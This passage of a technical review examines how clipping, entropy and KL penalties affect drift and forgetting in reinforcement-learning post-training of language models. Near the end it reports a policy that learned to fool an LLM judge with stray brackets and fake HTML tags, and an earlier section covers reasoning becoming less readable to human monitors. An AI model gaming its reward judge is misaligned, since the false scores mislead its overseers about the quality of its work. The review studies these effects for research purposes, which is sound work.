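Entropy can therefore fall by at most 20 per cent in a rollout step. Clip-higher does not change this limit, but it raises the largest possible increase from 20 to 28 per cent. These limits also compound over successive steps. Eleven steps at the maximum rate of decrease would remove more than 90 per cent of the entropy, so the theorem does not rule out collapse at either setting.

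Cai and colleagues object that clip-higher barely helps the unlikely tokens it is meant for. It raises the ceiling for a token with probability 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.0128. For a token with probability 0.8, the ceiling rises from 0.96 to 1, an increase fifty times as large. If only absolute probability mattered, clip-higher would mostly help tokens that are already likely. It still raises entropy because of which tokens the clip stops.

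### Why the two limits pull entropy in opposite directions

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, split the change in entropy from one small update into three parts. They derive the split for two idealised kinds of update, and the simpler version is

$$\Delta H\approx c\,\Big(\mathbb E[A\,s]\;+\;p_{\text{low}}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(-A,0)\,s\mid\text{low}\big]\;-\;p_{\text{high}}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(A,0)\,s\mid\text{high}\big]\Big)$$

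$$s=-\ln\pi(a)-H(\pi)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $c$ is a positive constant that includes the learning rate. "Low" refers to the tokens whose ratio is below the lower limit, and $p_{\text{low}}$ is their total probability under the current policy. "High" and $p_{\text{high}}$ are defined the same way for tokens above the upper limit. The quantity $s$ is positive for tokens that are rarer than average at that position and negative for more common ones. If "so" has a probability of 0.9 and "wait" has 0.1, $s$ is −0.22 for "so" and 1.98 for "wait".

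The first part is the effect of the rewards without clipping. It is negative when the rewards favour common tokens, the correlation that Petrenko and colleagues describe.

The second part comes from the lower limit, which cancels updates that would lower a token's probability further once it has already fallen a long way. If the token is rare, those updates would have reduced entropy, so the lower limit keeps entropy higher. The third part comes from the upper limit, which cancels updates that would raise a token's probability further. If the token is rare, those updates would have increased entropy, so the upper limit keeps entropy lower. Clip-higher works because raising the upper limit weakens this effect.

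The argument depends on clipped tokens being rare, which clipping alone doesn't guarantee. They are rare in pretrained language models because these models put nearly all their probability on one token at most positions. Park and colleagues prove the signs of the second and third parts for such positions, after a single simplified update on the most likely token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their condition requires that token to have a probability of at least about 0.987. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63 per cent of positions before training and at 86 per cent after 360 steps. The proof covers most positions but leaves out the uncertain ones, where the choice of token most affects the solution.

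To check the role of pretraining, the team also trained a model with freshly initialised weights, whose output distributions are close to uniform. Clipping had no consistent effect on its entropy.

### Tests with random and real rewards

Training with random rewards isolates the effects of the clip. When the reward has nothing to do with the response, the first part of the formula averages to zero, leaving only the clip's two effects. When Park and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with both $\varepsilon$ values at 0.2, entropy fell, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. Raising the upper limit increased entropy, and loosening the lower one reduced it. Entropy also fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and the pattern held when the team added a KL penalty.

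Their formula describes simplified updates, so they also tested AdamW, the optimiser that developers use. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model one ordinary update with real rewards, then ran the second update four times from copies of the resulting model and optimiser state: with no clipping, with only the lower limit, with only the upper limit, and with both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. These changes are tiny, but a run contains thousands of updates.

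When the team trained with real rewards throughout, entropy fell even without the upper limit, though less than with it. The rewards themselves lower entropy, so clip-higher can offset this effect but not remove it.

The team then measured whether higher entropy helps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times at each setting and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem:

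| Setting | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 | 53.5 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 | 50.2 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 | 58.5 |

Removing the upper limit left average accuracy about the same and widened the range of problems the model could solve. A search over 15 pairs of limits on a smaller model gave similar results. Entropy correlated closely with the share of problems solved at least once but showed no clear relation to average accuracy.

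*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier dispute over random rewards. One team found that Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved on a standard test after training on random rewards. The team attributed this to the upper limit, which leaves more room for likely tokens and might therefore strengthen memorised answers. Another team found no consistent improvement.

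Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on rewards decided by coin toss, without a KL penalty. Over a run, entropy fell with the clip and rose without it, although the clip never acted on more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. Park and colleagues' formula explains the fall, but it predicts no steady change under random rewards without a clip. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to a smaller effect that the formula leaves out, which grows with the square of the step size. In a choice between two tokens, this effect raises entropy if the more likely token has a probability above about 0.82, and lowers it otherwise. Test scores often improved without the clip and sometimes declined with it, so the clip can't explain the gains.

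In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained without a clip rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply. Park and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did not fail this way when trained without an upper limit, but it kept the lower limit and used real rewards.

Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy does not determine performance. Scores rose in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose. On harder problems, falling entropy could lock a weak model into wrong answers.

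### Upper limit, lower limit or both

If the clip holds back useful rare tokens, raising the upper limit should make learning faster. Qi and colleagues tested this by extending their experiment on rare tokens, in which they lifted *DAPO*'s limits for tokens with an old probability below 0.1. This time they also lifted each limit on its own:

- **No upper limit.** Entropy stayed high, but the reward rose hardly any faster than with *DAPO*'s limits.
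- **No lower limit.** The reward rose much faster at first, then dropped as entropy collapsed.
- **Neither limit.** Learning was both fast and stable, the best result of the three.

These results support *DAPO*'s reason for keeping the lower limit, since removing only that limit caused entropy to collapse. But they suggest that the upper limit mainly affects entropy, and that much of the speed comes from letting the policy stop producing rare tokens that lead to wrong answers. When both limits are removed, their effects on entropy partly offset each other.

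The method that Cai and colleagues propose, RIPO, points the same way. It allows a token with old probability $p$ to move until

$$|r-1|=\sqrt{\delta/p}$$

so a rare token gets a wide range in both directions. The paper presents this as a way to free rare tokens while restraining likely ones, and illustrates it with $\delta=0.02$, at which a token at 0.8 can rise only to about 0.93. Its main experiments use $\delta=0.05$, however. At that value the same token can reach 1, and the range is wider than GRPO's for every token, because $\sqrt{0.05/p}$ is never below 0.22. RIPO's advantage over GRPO therefore can't come from tighter limits on likely tokens.

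RIPO averaged 38.5 on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 28.5 for GRPO and 30.6 for *DAPO*'s rule. Entropy fell almost to zero under GRPO and grew uncontrollably under *DAPO*'s rule, while under RIPO it fell at first and then settled. Making probabilities easier to raise than to lower evidently works only if the difference is small. When the team made the upper limit much looser than the lower one, entropy exploded and the score on AIME 2024 dropped from 43.8 to below 29.

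### Adjusting the upper limit during training

A fixed upper limit can be too low in one run and too high in another. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, *DAPO*'s settings generally kept much more entropy than GRPO's, but the entropy of the 32-billion-parameter model sometimes rose uncontrollably on AppWorld.

ADAPO adjusts the upper clipping limit, $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, during training. It records the policy's entropy in the first round and starts with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ at 0.28. It multiplies $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ by 1.05 when entropy is below the recorded value and by 0.95 when entropy is above it, keeping the limit between 0.2 and 0.32. The lower clipping limit stays at 0.2. ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than training with *DAPO*'s fixed limits. However, the team that developed ADAPO got its best AppWorld result with RLOO, using one update per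 batch, which made clipping unnecessary.

Rounding errors can cancel the effect of clip-higher. Common training software stores log probabilities in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Near a probability of 0.01, rounding can shift each log probability by up to 0.016 and the log ratio by up to 0.031. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 adds 0.065 to the limit on the log ratio. The rounding errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but converting the log ratio back into a ratio magnifies the positive ones, so the computed ratio is too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of clip-higher's intended effect.

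Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format. In an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, entropy had collapsed under *DAPO*'s limits before these changes but rose rapidly afterwards. The entropy collapse in some published reports may therefore be due as much to the number format as to the algorithm.

In other cases, clip-higher only delays entropy collapse. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes successive attempts to train a 4-billion-parameter search agent on a small budget. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. The next two versions added a reward for high entropy, which was either too weak to stop the collapse or so strong that the output turned into noise. With clip-higher, entropy stayed healthy for longer but eventually collapsed.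 Verma warns that a short test run can make such a delay look like a solution.

The version that worked kept the upper limit at 1.28 and added Clip-Cov, which switches off the gradient for the small fraction of tokens that contribute most to the correlation between probability and advantage. Entropy then fell slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. This is one practitioner's experience with one agent, but it fits Park and colleagues' finding that real rewards keep lowering entropy even without an upper limit.

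### Equal entropy, different policies

A policy can move away from its starting point even if its entropy stays near the starting value. ADAPO compares the current policy with a fixed number taken from the first round, but that number measures only how spread out the probabilities were, not which tokens they belonged to.

Suppose the starting model gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1, and the trained policy has these the other way round. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.33. The KL divergence between them is

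$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}=0.8\ln 9\approx1.76\text{ nats}$$

and the total variation distance is 0.8. The policy now does most of the time what it used to do rarely, and its entropy is the same as before.

The clip allows this reversal in 17 rollout steps with both limits at 0.2, and in 14 with clip-higher. Entropy rises to 0.69 during the reversal and then returns to 0.33. ADAPO would respond to the rise by tightening the upper limit, but only to a ratio of 1.2, which could delay the reversal by at most three steps. Training charts show entropy averaged over many positions, so a rise at one position can also hide a fall at another.

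Entropy does measure a distance from a fixed distribution, but the wrong one for this purpose. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\ln V-H(\pi)$$

Keeping entropy high limits how far the policy can move from a model that picks every token uniformly at random, but it does not directly limit how far the policy can move from the starting model.

Preserving entropy can even increase drift, because high entropy goes with low drift only where the starting model was also uncertain. With the same starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a collapsed policy that always writes "so" has a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats from the starting model, while one that gives both words 0.5 has a divergence of 0.51. If the starting model had been evenly split, the collapsed policy would have the larger divergence, at 0.69 nats.

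### Does clip-higher preserve the starting model's range?

Clip-higher may help preserve solutions that the starting model would sometimes have found, which a KL penalty protects poorly. The policy can still produce these solutions if rare tokens keep some probability. GRPO's penalty barely changes when the policy loses such a solution, but the divergence in the opposite direction, of the starting model from the current policy, grows without bound as the probability of "wait" goes to zero. Keeping some probability on rare tokens limits this second divergence.

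Two results support raising the upper limit. Park and colleagues' model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts when it was trained without an upper limit. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then AppWorld, or in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task because they had lost the ability to explore, while those first trained with *DAPO*'s limits still had plenty of entropy and kept learning.

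Cai and colleagues' results go against it. They gave their 8-billion-parameter models 128 attempts at each problem from two 2025 competitions, AIME and HMMT. The model trained with *DAPO*'s limits solved 40.0 per cent of the AIME problems and 26.7 per cent of the HMMT problems at least once. The model trained with GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed, solved 53.3 and 30.0 per cent. Entropy rises as much when probability spreads over poor continuations as when it spreads over good ones, and *DAPO*'s higher entropy evidently did not produce useful alternatives.

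A model can solve many problems and still be far from the starting model. The upper limit applies only to tokens with a positive advantage, so clip-higher helps rare tokens that earn rewards but does not directly preserve the starting model's other habits. *DAPO* reports that the model almost never checked or reconsidered its earlier steps at the start of training and did so distinctly later. The paper presents this change as a success, but it is also a large move away from the starting model.

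## How far models move when trained without the penalty

Nothing in a recipe like *DAPO* stops a policy from drifting far from the starting model over a run. In most measured runs without a KL penalty, however, the policy stays fairly close to that model on the training task. The results are less reassuring for other tasks and for how readable the model's reasoning remains.

### Slow divergence and small weight changes

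Zhu and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with DAPO and no KL penalty, for 150 to 320 rollout steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For one run they plotted the KL divergence per token, which rose steadily. They take this as confirmation that the clip restrains the policy, as their lemma about single steps suggests. But a slow-moving policy with no limit on its total drift would produce the same curve, so the plot is evidence that the policy moved slowly but provides little evidence about where it would stop.

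Some of this divergence comes from learning, so a low divergence can mean that the model has learned less. The team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model several times, freezing a different set of weights each time. In the run where divergence rose most slowly, the model averaged 53.8 per cent on four mathematics tests after 320 steps, compared with 57.4 per cent when all the weights could change.

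They also compared the weights of published models before and after training, and measured the share whose stored value was unchanged. This share was between 36 and 92 per cent after RLVR, and between 0.6 and 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of written answers. The table gives some of the cases.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
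|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | DAPO without a penalty, mathematics | 79.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | GRPO, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | ProRL, mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7% |

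Of these RLVR models, only the one in the first row, which the team trained itself, is known to have been trained without a KL penalty. ProRL used one, and the paper lists no coefficient for the other published models. The 14-billion-parameter pair is the fairest comparison between the two kinds of training, because both models started from the same weights and reached similar math scores.

The figures also depend on how precisely the software stores each weight. These models use the low-precision bfloat16 format. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight stays the same until its unrounded value has moved by about 0.00006. At DAPO's learning rate, that takes about 60 updates in the same direction. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent lack of change disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated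 their own training in a 32-bit format and got models that performed identically but did not have a block of unchanged weights.

Rounding only partly explains why weights appear unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that their training software accumulates updates in 32-bit precision, so updates in a consistent direction eventually add up to enough to cross the rounding threshold. A weight appears unchanged if its updates were weak or cancelled out, leaving a net change of less than about 0.4 per cent of its value.

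The paper also compares whole weight matrices before and after training, which doesn't depend on counting unchanged weights. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its *singular values* measure how much. After RLVR, the directions of greatest stretch had hardly rotated and the singular values were nearly identical to those of the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. This is evidence about RLVR in general, not specifically about training without the penalty. One of the models was ProRL's, which was trained with a KL penalty, and the paper does not give the penalty settings of the others.

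### Why a policy's own samples keep it close

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy already produces, so it mostly shifts probability among them. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it therefore favours solutions close to the starting policy, even with no penalty for moving away. Supervised learning can move a model further because it can train the model on text that it would never have written.

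The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to zero in the reinforcement learning runs. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, to compare reinforcement learning with supervised training at equal accuracy on the new task. On six unrelated tests, including MMLU, the language models trained with reinforcement learning scored almost as well as before. The scores of the supervised models fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

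The team then looked for a measure of change that would predict this forgetting. Because large models are expensive to train, they used a small network that had learned to sort images of digits into odd and even, and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could reach perfect accuracy. With about 500 runs per method, they fitted a curve to each measure and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

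| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the starting policy from the trained one | 0.96 |
| KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting one | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Size of the change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

All the distances between policies were measured on the new task. In the language models, this distance explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting, a weaker but still substantial relationship. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, since some models forgot a lot after small changes and others forgot little after large ones.

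The team trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods to find out which feature of reinforcement learning keeps the divergence low. Two methods used the policy's own samples, and two used fixed data from elsewhere. Within each pair, one method used only correct responses and the other also used wrong ones.

| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
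|---|---|---|
| The policy's own samples | 1–0 Reinforce: small divergence | GRPO: small divergence |
| Fixed data from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning: larger divergence | SimPO: larger divergence |

Learning from wrong responses made little difference, so the source of the responses appears to be what matters. This contradicts another team's explanation, which credited learning from wrong responses.

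Supervised training does not have to cause large drift, however. In the digit task, the team could calculate the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one. A network trained on labels from that policy forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model that had already been through reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Drift seems to depend on the target distribution, which is usually close to the current policy when training uses that policy's own samples.

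A policy can sample its own responses and still be trained toward a distant target. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes the responses, but a teacher model given extra context sets the target probabilities for each token. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that this method produces more KL drift than is necessary for the same success rate.

Shenfeld and colleagues support their account with a theorem, but it applies to an idealised family of policies that, they note, does not generally include neural networks. Their experiments used each batch of responses once or twice, and they did not study training on older samples, such as those used for the later updates in each *DAPO* rollout step. Drift can also be large with fresh samples, as in the Countdown experiments, where the policy still moved far from the reference policy.

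### Abilities outside the training task

Tests of unrelated abilities can make forgetting look milder than it is. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies often used datasets older than the models. A model may have seen similar material many times, which makes those abilities easier to keep. Other studies trained on a single narrow task.

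They therefore trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model did on other benchmarks before and after training on all five.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 56.9 | 65.1 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
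| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 51.2 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 35.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 68.2 | 47.6 | 61.4 | 59.9 |
| CharXiv (describing charts) | 71.6 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| CountBenchQA (counting objects) | 82.9 | 70.1 | 53.2 | 68.0 |
| Average of all 11 benchmarks | 59.5 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 50.9 |

All three methods apparently ran without a KL penalty, since the team labels its results for GRPO with a penalty separately. The average fell by 6 to 9 points. Scores on MathVista rose, but scores on MathVision, another test of visual mathematics, fell with all three methods. Supervised fine-tuning did even worse, at 44.9. The GRPO model also got worse at tasks from the sequence itself. By the end it solved 15 per cent of the navigation problems, down from 21 per cent before any training.

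These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. The sequence of tasks may explain part of the difference, since drift can accumulate across all five. The kind of model may also matter. The 32-billion-parameter text model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, for example, scored slightly higher on MMLU after training without a penalty.

The results also do not establish that a penalty would have prevented the loss. On the five training tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model finished with an average of 52.2 with the penalty and 48.5 without it. Across three model sizes, however, the penalty consistently slowed learning and did not consistently improve final accuracy. The comparison on general benchmarks does not include the model trained with the penalty.

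### Readable reasoning

A checker that scores only the final answer does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. People who supervise reasoning models often rely on that reasoning to see what the model is doing, so a loss of readability matters even if accuracy improves.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested this on three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with either DAPO's method or supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The DAPO runs used the original clip limits of 0.2 and 0.28. They list no KL coefficient among their settings, so the runs probably had no penalty, as in *DAPO*. They used each batch for only one round of updates, so the clip had little or no effect.

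The researchers measured readability by cutting each solution off at ten points and asking three other small models, which did not see the problem, to guess the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the answer the trained model eventually gave, even if that answer was wrong. More readable reasoning should let a reader guess the answer earlier.

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after DAPO than after supervised training, while Qwen's was about equally readable after both. The gap remained when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. In one solution, a Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog, which the problem never mentioned.

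The researchers explain the difference by how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems but kept writing new questions after its answer, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started with almost no correct answers and had to learn new behaviour. If the researchers are right, a model trained with reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point when it can already solve the problems, and its language drifts when it can't. The explanation is plausible, but three models and one dataset are too few to rule out other differences between the model families as the cause.

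The test is also biased because it compares DAPO with supervised training on clear, human-written solutions. Supervised training may have caused some of the gap by making the reasoning more regular than it was at the start. The reader models also had at most about 1 billion parameters, so a person might be able to follow text that they processed poorly.

Each run also seems to have changed the model in a different way. When models trained from different random seeds read each other's reasoning, the DAPO-trained Llama and Gemma models did worse than their supervised counterparts. If so, relying on one such model to monitor another would be risky, even if both learned the same task from the same starting weights.

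Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting language drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. They define language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for problem $x$. People sometimes give wrong answers, so the divergence becomes infinite as the model's probability of a wrong answer reaches zero.

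That result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose people answer a problem correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the model keeps the human mix of solutions among both correct and wrong answers. Reaching 99 per cent accuracy requires a drift of only 0.14 nats, and 99.99 per cent requires 0.60. The model's reasoning would remain perfectly readable. The divergence approaches infinity because the model stops making human mistakes altogether. Measured in the opposite direction, it would stay finite, as it did for the ideal policy under a fixed anchor.

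The researchers acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on very hard problems nearly all human reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that writes the same reasoning and then answers correctly must be using the words differently. This argument is somewhat persuasive for problems people almost never solve, but when people sometimes succeed, the model can produce more of the reasoning that works without using words differently.

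Reasoning can be hard to read even when a model is trained with a KL penalty. DeepSeek trained its early reasoning model, R1-Zero, with a small KL penalty against a reference policy that changed during training, and the model still mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek improved readability by adding a reward for consistent language, though this reduced performance somewhat.

### Safety behaviour

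*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of changes in safety behaviour, but it does not establish what happens without a penalty. The researchers trained four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, flattering the user and accepting correction. On average, scores moved by 1.53 percentage points after RLVR and 4.96 after supervised fine-tuning.

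The RLVR runs, which the researchers call KL-anchored, used a KL penalty with $\beta=0.005$. No RLVR run used $\beta=0$, so the results do not show how much the penalty contributed. The supervised runs also made about twice as many updates, at two to four times the learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

One of their other experiments gives a hint. They added a KL penalty to supervised training and measured how far the scores moved in two of the models:

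| Penalty coefficient in supervised training | Average shift in scores (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 |

A KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, ten times the one in the RLVR runs, removed less than a tenth of the shift. This suggests the penalty was not the main reason RLVR changed behaviour so little. But the same coefficient can have a different effect in the two kinds of training, because the penalty competes with a different objective in each.

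Some individual shifts were larger than the average. Of 60 combinations of model and behaviour, the researchers classed 47 as equivalent to the starting model within 5 points, 10 as uncertain and 3 as changed. All three changes were in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up facts more often.

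### What the measures can miss

**Divergence on the wrong prompts.** A divergence measured on the training problems has the same blind spot as the KL penalty, since it leaves out other tasks. Luo and colleagues prove a bound that uses an earlier task instead. For a reward between 0 and 1,

$$|\text{change in average reward}|\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of a response and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the earlier task, measured on text that the earlier policy wrote. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.0001 nats is still compatible with a loss of 22 percentage points. At 0.002 nats, the bound no longer rules out anything. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a low average is not enough to exclude a large one.

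This does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that, among many runs with the same starting model and task, those that diverged more on the new task forgot more. That finding helps rank such runs by forgetting, but it doesn't establish how much divergence is safe for a different model or a sequence of tasks.

A small average KL divergence per token can include large changes at a few positions. Suppose a policy writes 1,000-token solutions, and training swaps the probabilities of "so" and "wait", 0.9 and 0.1, at only ten positions. Each swap contributes 1.76 nats, so the average over the solution is 0.0176 nats per position. This is less than the 0.02 nats per position that an ideal clip allows in a single rollout step, but the model now favours the opposite word at ten points where the solution could branch.

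In the 8-billion-parameter DAPO run, about 1.6 billion weights changed and the other 80 per cent stayed the same. Small changes add up because a network computes each token's score, or *logit*, by summing over thousands of weights. If 4,096 inputs each have a value of 1, raising every corresponding weight by 0.001 raises the logit by 4.1. In a choice between two tokens, that raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.87. At DAPO's learning rate, 1,000 updates in the same direction could move each weight by 0.001.

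The number of unchanged weights also depends on how the network is parameterized. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices without changing its outputs. When they trained the rotated model, the weights that changed in those layers overlapped with those changed in the original model no more than expected by chance. A change confined to a few weights in one version of a network could be spread over many in an equivalent version, so the count alone cannot measure a change in behaviour.

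A single distance does not show what changed in a model. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared models by a statistical distance between the situations they reach while writing. Two models had moved by almost the same amount, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one kept 83 per cent of its earlier ability and the other kept 95 per cent. A third, trained with reinforcement learning, had moved by 0.01098 and forgotten almost nothing.

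### Separating the clip from other causes

The best-supported cause of small drift is training on the policy's own samples. In the four-method experiment, this kept divergence low without a penalty, and the range of learning rates overlapped with the range used for supervised training. Clipping was not essential, because 1–0 Reinforce, as Shenfeld and colleagues define it, has no probability ratio to clip.

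Their learning rates were 10 to 50 times DAPO's, so a very low learning rate was not essential either. A low rate probably still slows drift, and too high a rate can ruin a run despite the clip. Zhu and colleagues used DAPO's method to train small add-on matrices while keeping the original weights frozen. When they aimed these matrices at the directions of greatest stretch, training often collapsed at the higher learning rates, even though the clip limits were the same as in the runs that didn't collapse.

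Some of the changes may be small because the runs were short. In one of the team's runs without a penalty, the share of changed weights was still growing between 240 and 1,200 gradient updates. ProRL trained for more than 3,000 steps and, despite its penalty, left 38 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 46 to 54 per cent in three other GRPO models that started from the same weights. However, it also trained on a wider mix of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

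None of these studies varies the clip range while measuring distance from the starting model. The clip-higher experiments varied it, but they measured entropy and accuracy. Isolating the clip's effect would take several runs without the penalty that start from the same model and use the same learning rate and number of updates, but different clip ranges. Each run would need several updates per batch for the clip to have an effect, and researchers would have to measure divergence on unrelated prompts as well as the training problems.

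## Ways to restore a limit on total drift

To limit total drift, a method has to compare the policy with the model that training started from. Several methods that researchers call anchors use a more recent model instead, so, like clipping, they don't limit total drift over a long run.

| Remedy | Compares the policy with | Limits total drift? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed reference policy | The starting model | Yes, if the weight is large enough | A second model in memory, often slower learning |
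| KL penalty with reference resets | A snapshot that training replaces from time to time | No | A second model in memory, often more updates |
| Correct responses from a reference policy in every batch | Usually a recent checkpoint | No | Extra text generation |
| Stopping rule on measured KL divergence | The starting model | Yes, on the prompts measured | Occasional scoring, and any learning past the threshold |

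### A small fixed penalty

The simplest remedy is to restore the KL penalty with a small weight and keep its reference policy fixed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on ProRL, argues for a small weight because DAPO's argument against the penalty often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning, so training did not need to move it as far. NVIDIA found that a higher sampling temperature only delayed entropy collapse and that clip-higher slowed it, but that a penalty with $\beta=0.0001$ was a stronger and more stable solution.

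The finished ProRL model gained 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but those gains come from the whole training recipe, not just the KL penalty. NVIDIA also reset the reference policy during the run, so ProRL is evidence for a small KL penalty but not for keeping the reference policy fixed.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, did keep the reference policy fixed. Their method, Archer, splits each response by entropy. The fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, which are mostly words that steer the reasoning, get a wide clip range and no KL penalty. The rest, which tend to carry facts or finish words, get a range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a penalty with $\beta=0.001$. The team then varied each limit on the low-entropy tokens and tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems:

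| Limit on low-entropy tokens | Loose | Middle | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.005 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 26.2 |
| Clip $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 24.6 |

Without the penalty, entropy dropped quickly and the model began to repeat itself. A penalty weight of 0.005 kept it closer to the starting model but slowed learning. Loosening the clip had a similar effect to weakening the penalty, which suggests that each limit can partly replace the other in keeping a run stable. This doesn't show that they are interchangeable as limits on drift, because the comparisons measure scores and stability, not distance from the starting model. The paper lists only one score per setting, so some of the 3-point differences may be chance.

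The penalty's value depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small models on GSM8K, once with a rule-based checker and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on the test problems:

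| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

The KL penalty was useless or harmful when the reward came from a rule, but when it came from a judge, the larger model ended up far worse than it began unless it was trained with the penalty. In these runs, the policy learned to confuse the judge with stray brackets and made-up HTML tags.

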